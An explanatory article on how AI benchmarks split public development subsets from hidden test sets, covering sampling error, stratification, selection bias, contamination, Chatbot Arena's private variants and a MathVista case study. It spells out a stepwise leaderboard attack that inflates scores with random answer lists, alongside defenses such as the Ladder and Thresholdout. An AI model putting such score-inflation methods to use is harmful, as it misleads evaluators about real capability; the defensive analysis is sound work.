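# Public development subsets and hidden test sets in AI capability benchmarks

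## What public subsets and hidden test sets are for

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues write that a benchmark's content consists of the questions, an answer key, a rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and a procedure that combines the results on individual items into a single score. In the simplest case, each answer is right or wrong and the score is the accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

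Many benchmarks have two parts. The makers release one part, the public subset, with its answers so that developers can check their systems quickly and cheaply. They keep back a larger or separate part, the hidden set, and take the official score from that. The public-hidden gap is a system's score on the public subset minus its score on the hidden set.

### Training, validation and test data

The division between development and test data comes from ordinary machine learning practice, where a developer splits the available data into training, validation and test sets. A learning algorithm fits the model's parameters to the training set. The developer then compares variants of the model on the validation set (or development set) and picks one. Finally, the developer uses the test set to estimate how the chosen model will perform on new data. The validation score cannot provide that estimate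 because the developer used it to choose the model. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) reserve the word "test" for data that played no part in developing the model, so data that guided a choice of settings remain development data.

Benchmarks for large language models fit this scheme, except that they usually supply no training set. Companies train their models on text from much of the internet, and benchmark makers don't control what that text includes. The public subset serves as the validation set and the hidden set as the test set. The names vary between benchmarks ("validation split", "development set", "public split"), but the roles are the same.

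### Why publish some items and hide the rest

Running a model over a benchmark takes time and money, and developers who adjust a model want to test it again after each change. *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that large benchmarks can take tens of hours per model on the small processors that run models on a user's own device. It also reports that using 1,500 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, made testing up to eight times faster on data-centre hardware. Cost also limits the size of the official test. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law with 1,670 items, limits its hidden test to 500 items so that adding a new model to the leaderboard has a bounded cost, and it releases a validation split of the same shape.

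Developers also need public items to find their own mistakes. A score depends on both the model and the harness, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model during a test. If the harness cuts off long answers, a capable model will fail, and developers can spot the problem most quickly by comparing individual outputs with the correct answers. Hidden sets seldom allow this comparison. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, returns only aggregate scores for its private part.

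Public subsets also make results reproducible. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. The public tasks come with prompts, tool sets and reference solutions, so anyone can repeat the measurement, while the private tasks protect the leaderboard.

Hiding the test set protects mainly against leakage and tuning. Leakage happens when text on the open web ends up in training data, where a model that has seen an answer can repeat it without being able to work it out. Truong and colleagues recall an early case in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Tuning can inflate scores even when nothing has leaked into the training data. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, Oshindonga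 and Oshikwanyama, explains that when teams keep adjusting their prompts after looking at the same sentences, the prompts come to suit those sentences in particular, and the reported score ends up too high.

Hiding a test set also prevents outsiders from checking for wrong answer keys and forces them to trust whoever runs the test. Truong and colleagues point to private operators who sell access or consulting to the companies whose models they rank. They propose keeping the questions and answers private but publishing everything about the design, including what the benchmark is supposed to measure, how it is scored, and the evidence for the makers' interpretation of the score.

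### Forms of access

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels for how open a benchmark is, from fully public data, through questions released without answers, to closed sets. Four forms matter for comparing a public score with a hidden one.

| Form of access | What outsiders receive | Who computes the score | Main way items get out |
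|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Questions and answers | Anyone | Copies on the web enter training data |
| Questions public, answers hidden | Questions | The makers, from answers that developers send in | Others work out and post the answers |
| Semi-private | Nothing in advance, but the questions pass through the model company's servers | The makers, who query the model remotely | The company logs the queries |
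| Fully private | Nothing | The makers or a neutral host, who run the system in a closed environment | A breach, or an insider |

Semi-private test sets exist because companies sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which sends a customer's questions to the company's servers and returns the answers. Testing a model this way exposes the questions to the company. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* policy, which governs tests on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, therefore requires companies to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that limited leakage is still possible over time. It also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's most restricted set, which is not sent to any commercial API, as "theoretically free from leakage".

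In a fully private test, developers send their models to the tester instead of receiving the test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), opened such a program in July 2026. Data owners provide a dataset that nobody else can access, and NIST tests the submitted models on it in a sequestered environment. Besides preventing leaks, this lets NIST use data that the owners would never agree to publish.

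Some hidden sets are protected only by a promise not to look at them. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* will publish all 600 of its items with their answers and mark 180 of them as "blind", and teams that submit systems commit not to look at those 180. The table classes the whole benchmark as public, including the "blind" items.

### How far chance alone can move a score

Benchmark makers can divide the items by simple random sampling, which gives every item the same chance of selection. They can also use stratified sampling, in which they first sort the items into categories, or strata, such as topics, and then sample at random within each one so that every category makes up the same share of the sample as of the whole benchmark.

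Take the random sample first. Suppose a system can answer a share p of all questions of some kind. Each item it meets counts 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5.0 percentage points for 100 questions, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.7 for 5,000. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, so a system that can answer half of all such questions could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60% on a public subset of 100. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

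The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they are not. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The standard error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The formula above is for the wider universe. If a developer only wants to know what a system would score on the full benchmark of N items, a random subset of n items gives a somewhat more precise estimate, because it already contains part of the benchmark. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil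 and colleagues, 2024) gives the correction, which is to multiply the variance by 1 − n/N. For 1,000 items out of 5,000, this lowers the standard error from 1.6 points to 1.4.

The gap between a model's public and hidden scores has sampling error from both scores, and the two variances add. With 100 public items, 1,000 hidden items and 50% accuracy on each, the standard error of the gap is √(5.0² + 1.6²), or about 5.2 points. Nearly all of this comes from the small public subset, so enlarging the hidden set would hardly reduce it.

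### What stratifying removes

Stratifying reduces this error, but only one part of it. Let topic k make up a share W of the benchmark, and let the system's accuracy on that topic be pₖ. The variance of a single item then splits into two sums over the topics:

p(1 − p) = Σ Wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σ Wₖ (pₖ − p)²

The first sum is the variation within topics and the second is the variation between them. A random sample is subject to both, since it may happen to contain too many items from an easy topic. A stratified sample keeps each topic's share fixed, so the second sum drops out. Kumar and Raj (2016) give an extreme example in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*. If a system gets every item right in one group and every item wrong in the other, one item from each group is enough to know its accuracy exactly.

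Real topics are far less uniform than that. Suppose a benchmark has two equally large topics, and a system scores 70% on one and 30% on the other. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.21 lies within the topics and 0.04 between them. With 100 items, stratifying by topic reduces the standard error only from 5.0 points to 4.6, even though a 40-point gap between topics would be remarkable on most benchmarks. Fogliato and colleagues state the general result that a stratified sample with proportional shares is never less precise than a random sample of the same size, and that the gain depends on how alike the items within each stratum are. In their tests on image classifiers, where they grouped images by how likely a model was to classify them correctly, the gain ranged from none to about tenfold.

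Topics are a weaker guide than that. Das and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 1,500 MMLU questions and another 100 stratified by the exam's 57 subjects. Under both methods, subset scores differed from full scores by an average of 0.85 points. They attribute this to the subset size, at which a random sample has little error left to remove. The formula suggests another reason, which applies at any size. If a model averages 70% and its accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 12 points, differences between subjects account for about 7% of the total variance, so stratifying by subject reduces the standard error by less than 5%.

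Benchmark makers still have good reasons to stratify, because it guarantees that a small subset covers every topic and lets them report results for each topic separately. Akarajaradwong and colleagues put 29 or 30 items from each of 17 areas of law into their hidden test, which suits comparisons between areas. With 30 items, though, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

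### Four sources of a gap

On a benchmark with 40 public and 1,000 hidden items, four systems could each get 28 of the public items right (70%) and 600 of the hidden ones (60%). The ten-percentage-point gap can have a different cause for each system.

Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from testing on a finite number of items. System A, which nobody has tuned, can answer 60% of such questions but scored higher by luck. A system of that ability answers 28 or more out of 40 correctly about one time in eight.

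A split difference is a real difference in difficulty or content between the public subset and the hidden set. Suppose a benchmark's makers put 30 easy and 10 hard items in the public subset but fill the hidden set with equal numbers of each. System B, which answers 80% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, would score 70% on the public subset and 60% on the hidden set.

Selection bias is the upward bias in a score that someone reports because it was the best of several on the same items. The developers of system C tried six prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and published the best public result. For six independent tries, the best result will be about 28 out of 40 (70%), as calculated in the next section. Adaptive overfitting occurs when developers repeatedly adjust a system in response to its scores, so that it comes to fit those particular items even though it never trained on their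 answers.

Exposure, also called contamination, is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. System D's training data included the answers to 10 public items. It answered all 10 correctly, along with 18 of the other 30, which is its usual 60%.

Telling these systems apart requires information beyond the two scores: the standard error, the results of people or untuned older models on both parts, the number of variants the developers tried, or a search of the training data. The sources of a gap can also add up or cancel out. If the public items happened to be harder, that could completely hide system D's leak, and leaks of both public and hidden items would leave no gap. The ARC Prize Foundation watches for this last case and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that its semi-private set has been exposed.

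*MCP-Atlas* is similarly cautious about its own gaps, calling them an audit signal, a reason to look further, and drawing no conclusion about memorization. Most models did better on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 points, and models from the same company tended to have similar gaps. With 500 tasks on each side, the standard error of a gap is at most about 3 points, so luck in a single model's answers is a poor explanation for the largest gaps. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could a somewhat easier public half, which would raise every gap because all the models faced the same two sets of tasks.

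## How choosing the best score on a public subset inflates it

In the example above, the developers of system C reported 70% instead of 60% because they tried six prompts on 40 public items and published the best score. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several tends to be one that luck raised.

### The best of k equally good systems

Suppose a developer has k systems, each of which can answer a share p of all questions of some kind, and tests them all on the same n items. Each score is p plus a chance error. With more than a few dozen items, the errors closely follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve whose standard deviation is the standard error, σ = √(p(1 − p) / n). The score of system i is therefore

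scoreᵢ = p + σzᵢ

where zᵢ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since p and σ are the same for all the systems, the one with the largest z gets the highest score. If the errors are independent,

expected best score = p + σ · m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. The selection bias is σ · m(k).

For two systems, m(k) follows from the fact that the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The expected average of z₁ and z₂ is zero and the expected distance between them is 2/√π, so m(2) = 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger k, the maximum is below a value x only if all k variables are. This has probability Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single variable is below x, and m(k) can be computed from it by numerical integration. The table shows the bias in percentage points for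 systems with a true accuracy of 50%.

| Systems tried (k) | m(k) | Bias with 100 items | Bias with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 5.1 |

A developer who tries 20 such systems on 100 items can expect to report a best score of about 59%. With 1,000 items, the expected best score is about 53%. For system C, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points, and m(6) is 1.27. The bias is their product, 9.8 points, so the expected best result is about 28 out of 40.

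The number of items affects the bias more than the number of tries does. Going from 20 tries to 1,000 less than doubles the bias, while testing on 100 items instead of 1,000 more than triples it. The best score on a small public subset is therefore a poor one to publish.

On the hidden set, the winner is tested on new items, so the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over and its expected score is p. The public-hidden gap is then σ · m(k) on average, even if the two parts are equally hard and nothing has leaked. This holds only if the developer chose the system by its score on the public subset. If a developer submits all 20 systems for official scoring and publishes the best hidden score, that score is inflated too, although less so with a larger hidden set.

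These results don't depend much on the scores being normally distributed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove that the best of two or more independent scores from the same distribution has a higher expected value than a single score, unless the scores don't vary. If a single score falls below x with probability F(x), the best of k scores does so with probability F(x)ᵏ, which is smaller whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1.

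### Similar systems and unequal systems

For most real comparisons the table overstates the bias, because the errors aren't independent. Six prompts for the same model will mostly succeed and fail on the same items. Suppose that any two systems' errors have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a part that all the systems share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every score up or down by the same amount, so it has no influence on which system wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the systems' own parts contribute to the bias:

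bias = σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(k)

A developer can estimate ρ from the results on individual items. Two systems disagree on an item when one is right and the other wrong. If two systems with the same accuracy p disagree on a share d of the items, then 1 − ρ = d / (2p(1 − p)). At 50% accuracy, independent systems disagree on half of the items. If any two of 20 prompts disagree on only 10 of 100 items, 1 − ρ is 0.2, and the bias falls from 9.3 points to 4.2. The subset may still happen to suit all 20 prompts, but it is just as likely to be unusually hard for all of them, so this shared luck adds no bias on average.

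Competition entries can also be similar in this way. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) took the private test data from a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, and repeatedly split it into random halves. The scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose or fell together from one half to the other. Blum and Hardt attributed this to related classifiers failing on roughly the same items.

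Real differences in quality also reduce the bias. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 systems have a standard deviation of 5 points, and σ is also 5 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the best one is expected to beat the average by 13.2. Half of the variance comes from differences in quality, so on average half of that lead is real, and the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by 6.6 points instead of 9.3. The bias is largest when all the systems are equally good, because the winner's whole lead is then due to chance.

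### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

So far the developer has built all k systems before seeing any score. Blum and Hardt note that in this situation, the probability that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n). Solving for ε shows that the largest error grows only with √(log k / n), which is why the bias in the table rises slowly.

Developers usually look at a score, change something and test again, so each version depends on the scores of earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy if the list of tests is known and independent of the data. Once earlier results influence later tests, the usual corrections no longer apply.

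Blum and Hardt show that an attack requiring no knowledge of the task can inflate the score much more. The attack works in a competition with n yes-or-no questions, where participants submit lists of answers and see only the total score.

1. The attacker submits k lists of random answers.
2. The leaderboard returns a score for each list.
3. The attacker discards every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submits the result.

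With 100 questions, the lists that survive step 3 get about 54 right on average. That is a tiny advantage on any one question, but a majority vote adds up the advantages of many lists. With 100 random lists, the vote gets about 70% right, while the best single list gets about 63%. With 400 lists, the vote gets about 86% and the best single list about 65%. On new questions, all of these submissions are right half of the time.

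The bias of the majority vote grows with √(k/n) until the score approaches 100%. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles this bias at first, but barely changes the bias from picking the single best submission. This is adaptive overfitting, because the final submission contains information about the hidden answers that the attacker extracted from the scores alone.

Blum and Hardt ran a simulation with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. Under Kaggle's scoring method, the final submission scored far above chance on the leaderboard but only about 50% on the other 8,000 answers. Rounding the scores does not prevent this if the rounding error is below 1/√n, where n is the number of public answers. That threshold is about 1.6 percentage points here, and Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places was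 well below it.

A developer who tries a hundred small changes to a prompt, keeps each one that raises the public score and combines them is doing a milder version of submitting random answers and combining those that score well. If most of the changes do nothing, the combined prompt's public score will overstate how good it is.

### The Ladder

The attack works because the leaderboard reveals a little information with every submission. Blum and Hardt propose a remedy, the Ladder mechanism, that withholds nearly all of it. They describe the mechanism in terms of error rates, but the description below uses accuracy.

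1. The host chooses a step size η, for example one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the host computes its score without showing it to anyone.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than η, the host publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the host just repeats the old best score.

A participant gets the same answer whether a new submission is slightly better than the current best, slightly worse or terrible. Random lists rarely beat the current best by a full step, so the attacker can no longer tell which ones to keep.

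The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the published best score stays close to the true accuracy of the best system submitted so far. The error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participants choose their submissions. The proof bounds how much they can learn from the leaderboard. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a score that rises by at least η each time can rise at most about 1/η times, and each time it takes one of about 1/η values. A list of when the score rose and to what value describes everything the leaderboard has revealed. There are few enough possible lists that the bound for systems fixed in advance can be extended to cover every system that could be submitted under any of them. A larger step reveals less but makes the published score coarser, and a step of the order of n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, balances the two effects.

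For 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the guarantee is only that the error stays below about 22 points with 95% confidence. The Ladder's error was much smaller in the simulation, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it. It stayed within the gain expected from picking the highest-scoring of k random lists, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists on 4,000 items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n).

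Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step size automatically, since the right size is hard to guess in advance. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. That standard error is small for two similar systems, so a small but consistent improvement can still pass. They describe the test as heuristic because submissions that depend on earlier scores violate its assumptions. On 1,785 real Kaggle submissions, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

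The Ladder is vulnerable to participants with several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder explains why heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little harm. Developers who check only whether their latest system scores well above the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

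### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues consider a more general problem, in which an analyst can analyze a training set in any way and uses a holdout set to check whether the findings are real. The analyst accesses the holdout set through their algorithm, Thresholdout.

1. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average, such as the accuracy of a particular system.
2. The algorithm computes that average on both sets.
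3. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that they are close, which is a single bit of information.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted to the training set, and the algorithm returns a figure with carefully calibrated random noise added.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. It ensures that the answers hardly depend on any single data point. An analyst who can't learn about individual items can't fit a system to them. This protection lasts through a long series of questions, even when each depends on the previous answers, although it weakens as the series goes on.

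With a holdout set of n independent samples, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, presents the n² limit as a limitation. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set. It relies on most answers being the expected ones, because a long record of such answers contains little information.

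Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use n samples to accurately answer many more than n² questions if each question may depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit by reporting only the best score so far, while the reusable holdout's algorithm, Thresholdout, confirms most results without giving a number.

An AI benchmark could use Thresholdout with little change, treating the public subset as the training set and the hidden set as the holdout. A developer would submit a system and learn either that its public score is close to its hidden score or, if not, roughly what the hidden score is. This would work only if both sets came from the same pool of items. If the hidden set were harder, even systems that had not overfitted would fail the comparison and use up the overfitting budget.

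Neither method can protect the public subset, though. Both require a host who controls all scoring, and anyone with the public answers can compute as many scores as they like.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also try many systems and report the best without having any test answers. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating strength from pairwise contests. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and one with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

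Arena users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed test set or answer key to memorise. The case therefore shows the effect of selection mostly by itself. However, Singh and colleagues found that users often repeat prompts, and they argue that companies which collect more Arena data can train their models to suit it. That effect is separate from the effect of choosing which score to publish.

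Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants on Arena under code names. The companies saw the results privately and could publish only the best variant. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. To count the variants, they collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found none from academic labs. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 variants then published one, which ranked second.

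To estimate the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated a model family with an average score of 1,200. If a company tested 20 variants and kept the best, the expected score rose by about 50 points. In another simulation, a weaker model family overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment on Chatbot Arena itself. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

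The confidence intervals around these scores were wide, extending roughly 20 points on either side for the identical copies. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference between identical models. The experiment is still valid, because a company that publishes the higher score is exploiting this kind of luck. For the two larger models, the 38-point difference is a little over two standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference in quality.

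### The operators' reply

LMArena, as the company behind the site was then called, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the simulated boost depends on how much the variants differ in quality, and that the researchers chose this difference arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this boost shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. It says that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. It also denies favouritism, saying that every company may test as many variants as the site has room for.

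Correcting an approximation brings the two sides' estimates of the boost from luck closer together. For identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of 6.3 points at 3,000 votes and a boost of 17.7 points from 50 tries. They approximate m(k) as √(2 ln k), which is too high when k is 50. With the exact value, 2.25, the boost is about 14 points, compared with LMArena's 11.

In the simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the score by 50 points, which implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would explain only about 3 of the 50 points, so most of the boost must come from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues call the whole boost a bias and stress that it does not vanish with more votes. But the part that remains is the chosen variant's real lead over the others,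 and LMArena is right that the variant's published score doesn't overstate how well it does on Arena.

A company that tests 27 variants can find a better one than a company that submits a single model. This may be unfair if only some companies know they are allowed to do it, because the ranking then partly reflects who knew. A variant that scores higher on Arena may not be better at anything else. After the release of Llama 4, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

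### What Arena has changed

Votes cast after a model's release serve as a hidden test set because they weren't used to choose the model. A score based only on these votes would have no selection bias. If Arena pools them with the earlier votes, a model chosen on 3,000 votes that collects 2,000 more would still have three-fifths of its original bias, so LMArena's 11 points would fall to about 7.

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a model's maker had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The site introduced a similar label, "preliminary", on September 18, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It applies to any model that Arena first tested anonymously, however many variants there were, and stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", which the rule does not define.

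LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, also promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and the release of all votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The current policy still includes the list, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now mentions only sharing portions of the data. A company that releases a model early through Arena itself must now confirm in writing that the version tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

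Arena has not adopted the two changes that would limit selection directly. Singh and colleagues asked it to publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw any, and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time for each company. Under the policy in force in October 2026, companies may still test multiple variants, limited only by the system's capacity, and they still receive the results in private. The practice is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models. A reader who sees a new model near the top of the leaderboard can't tell whether it was the only variant tested or the best of 27, and so can't work out how much selection inflated its score.

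## MathVista: a stratified subset that replaced its hidden test

MathVista is a benchmark of 6,141 mathematical questions about images, including charts, geometry diagrams and photographs. The few systems tested on both its public subset and its hidden test set scored about the same on each. Developers have since reported results almost entirely on the public subset, so this similarity has not been checked for newer systems.

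### How the makers drew the subset

*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) combines 5,405 questions from 28 existing datasets, with at most 400 from each, and 736 that Lu and colleagues collected for three new datasets. They intended the public subset, testmini, for developing models and for researchers with little computing power. It has 1,000 questions with answers. The hidden set, test, has the other 5,141 questions and was meant for "standard evaluation". Anyone can download the test questions, but Lu and colleagues withhold the answers to prevent contamination.

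This only partly protects the answers. The public record of each question names its source dataset, and 88% of the questions came from earlier datasets. A determined developer could probably look up many of the hidden answers there, and a model trained on those datasets may have already seen them. Such exposure would not create a gap between scores on the public subset and the hidden test.

Testmini is a stratified sample, with the 31 source datasets as the strata. Lu and colleagues wanted every source to be well represented and the overall mix to stay close to that of the whole benchmark. They describe two steps:

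1. Sample questions at random from each source, "with a threshold number of 4".
2. Sample the remaining questions at random, in proportion to each source's share of the whole benchmark.

The natural reading is that each source first contributes four questions, 124 in all, and the other 876 are divided in proportion to source size. A source with N questions then contributes about 4 + 876 × N/6,141. Compared with strict proportion, this would shift a few questions from large sources to small ones. PaperQA, a new dataset of 107 questions about figures in academic papers, would get 19 instead of 17, and FunctionQA, which has 400 questions about graphs of functions, would get 61 instead of 65.

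### What the two distances measure

Lu and colleagues report two numbers to show that testmini has nearly the same mix of sources as the whole benchmark. Let aᵢ be source i's share of testmini and bᵢ its share of the whole benchmark.

total variation distance = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

KL divergence = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

The total variation distance is the fraction of testmini one would have to swap to make the two mixes identical. Lu and colleagues report 0.035, or 35 of testmini's 1,000 questions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical mixes, compares the shares as ratios, so it rises more when a small source doubles its share than when a large source gains a few questions. The reported value is 0.008, which means that, on a geometric average, a testmini question comes from a source with about 1.008 times its proper share.

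A simple random sample would also have produced small numbers. With 31 sources, a random draw of 1,000 questions would typically have a total variation distance of about 0.06 and a KL divergence of about 0.013. Stratifying therefore cut the mismatch by roughly 40%, and most of what remains comes from deliberately over-representing small sources.

A mismatch of this size can't change a score much. The distance from testmini to the hidden set is 0.042, slightly larger than the distance to the whole benchmark, because the whole benchmark includes testmini. If a system were 20 percentage points better on the sources that testmini over-represents than on those it under-represents, its public score would be 0.8 points too high.

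Neither distance measures difficulty. Both would be the same even if the 61 FunctionQA questions in testmini were the easiest of the 400. The random draw within each source makes a systematic difference in difficulty unlikely, but it leaves the ordinary sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions. The only way to find out how much the two parts differ in difficulty is to run the same systems on both.

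### Nine systems on both parts

The test leaderboard on MathVista's project page lists ten systems, nine of which also appear on the testmini leaderboard in MathVista's code repository. The last column of the table gives the standard error of each gap, √(p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/5,141)), where p is the system's accuracy on all 6,141 questions.

| System | Testmini (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error |
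|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-Pro | 66.8 | 65.84 | +0.96 | 1.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus | 59.9 | 60.18 | −0.28 | 1.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B | 57.6 | 57.93 | −0.33 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 43.3 | 44.33 | −1.03 | 1.7 |
| SPHINX-MoE | 42.3 | 42.68 | −0.38 | 1.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 40.6 | 39.89 | +0.71 | 1.7 |
| PoT GPT-4 | 33.9 | 31.74 | +2.16 | 1.6 |
| CoT GPT-4 | 33.2 | 30.50 | +2.70 | 1.6 |
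| LLaVA (LLaMA-2-13B) | 26.1 | 25.40 | +0.70 | 1.5 |

The mean gap is 0.58 points, and no gap reaches two standard errors (the largest, for CoT GPT-4, is 1.7). The root-mean-square gap is 1.3 points, slightly less than we would expect from chance alone. The nine systems rank in the same order on both parts.

Most of the mean gap comes from the two GPT-4 entries, which are hardly independent evidence. In both, GPT-4 did not see the images but received captions written by Google's Bard chatbot and any text that character-recognition software found in them. The entries differ only in whether GPT-4 reasoned in words (chain of thought, or CoT) or wrote a program (program of thought, or PoT). If the captions happened to be more helpful for the testmini images, both scores would rise. The other seven systems have a mean gap of 0.05 points.

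Selection may have contributed too. Lu and colleagues ran only three AI systems on the hidden set, the two GPT-4 entries and LLaVA, and called all three "leading" based on their testmini scores. Four of the five caption-based systems had scored between 33.2% and 33.9% on testmini, so luck could easily have decided which of them led. All three chosen systems scored lower on the hidden set than on testmini. Lu and colleagues concluded from these results that testmini "effectively mirrors" the hidden set, but the results of six systems that other developers submitted later are better evidence for that conclusion.

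Similar total scores can hide differences between categories. InternVL2-Pro scored 81.1% on the statistical reasoning questions in testmini but 72.5% on those in test. Because statistical reasoning makes up about 30% of the benchmark, this 8.6-point gap is about three standard errors. The system scored 4.3 points lower on testmini than on test for questions about everyday images and other general scenes, which partly offset the gap in the total score. The leaderboards give scores in 12 overlapping categories for all nine systems, which makes 108 gaps. If these were independent, at least one would be this large by chance about one time in six. The statistical reasoning gap is therefore a reason to look at the system's development rather than evidence of overfitting.

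### How the public subset took over

By September 2024, the testmini leaderboard in the repository ranked 60 systems. The test leaderboard has ten, the newest from November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4V, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini models and xAI's Grok-2 have a testmini score but no test score.

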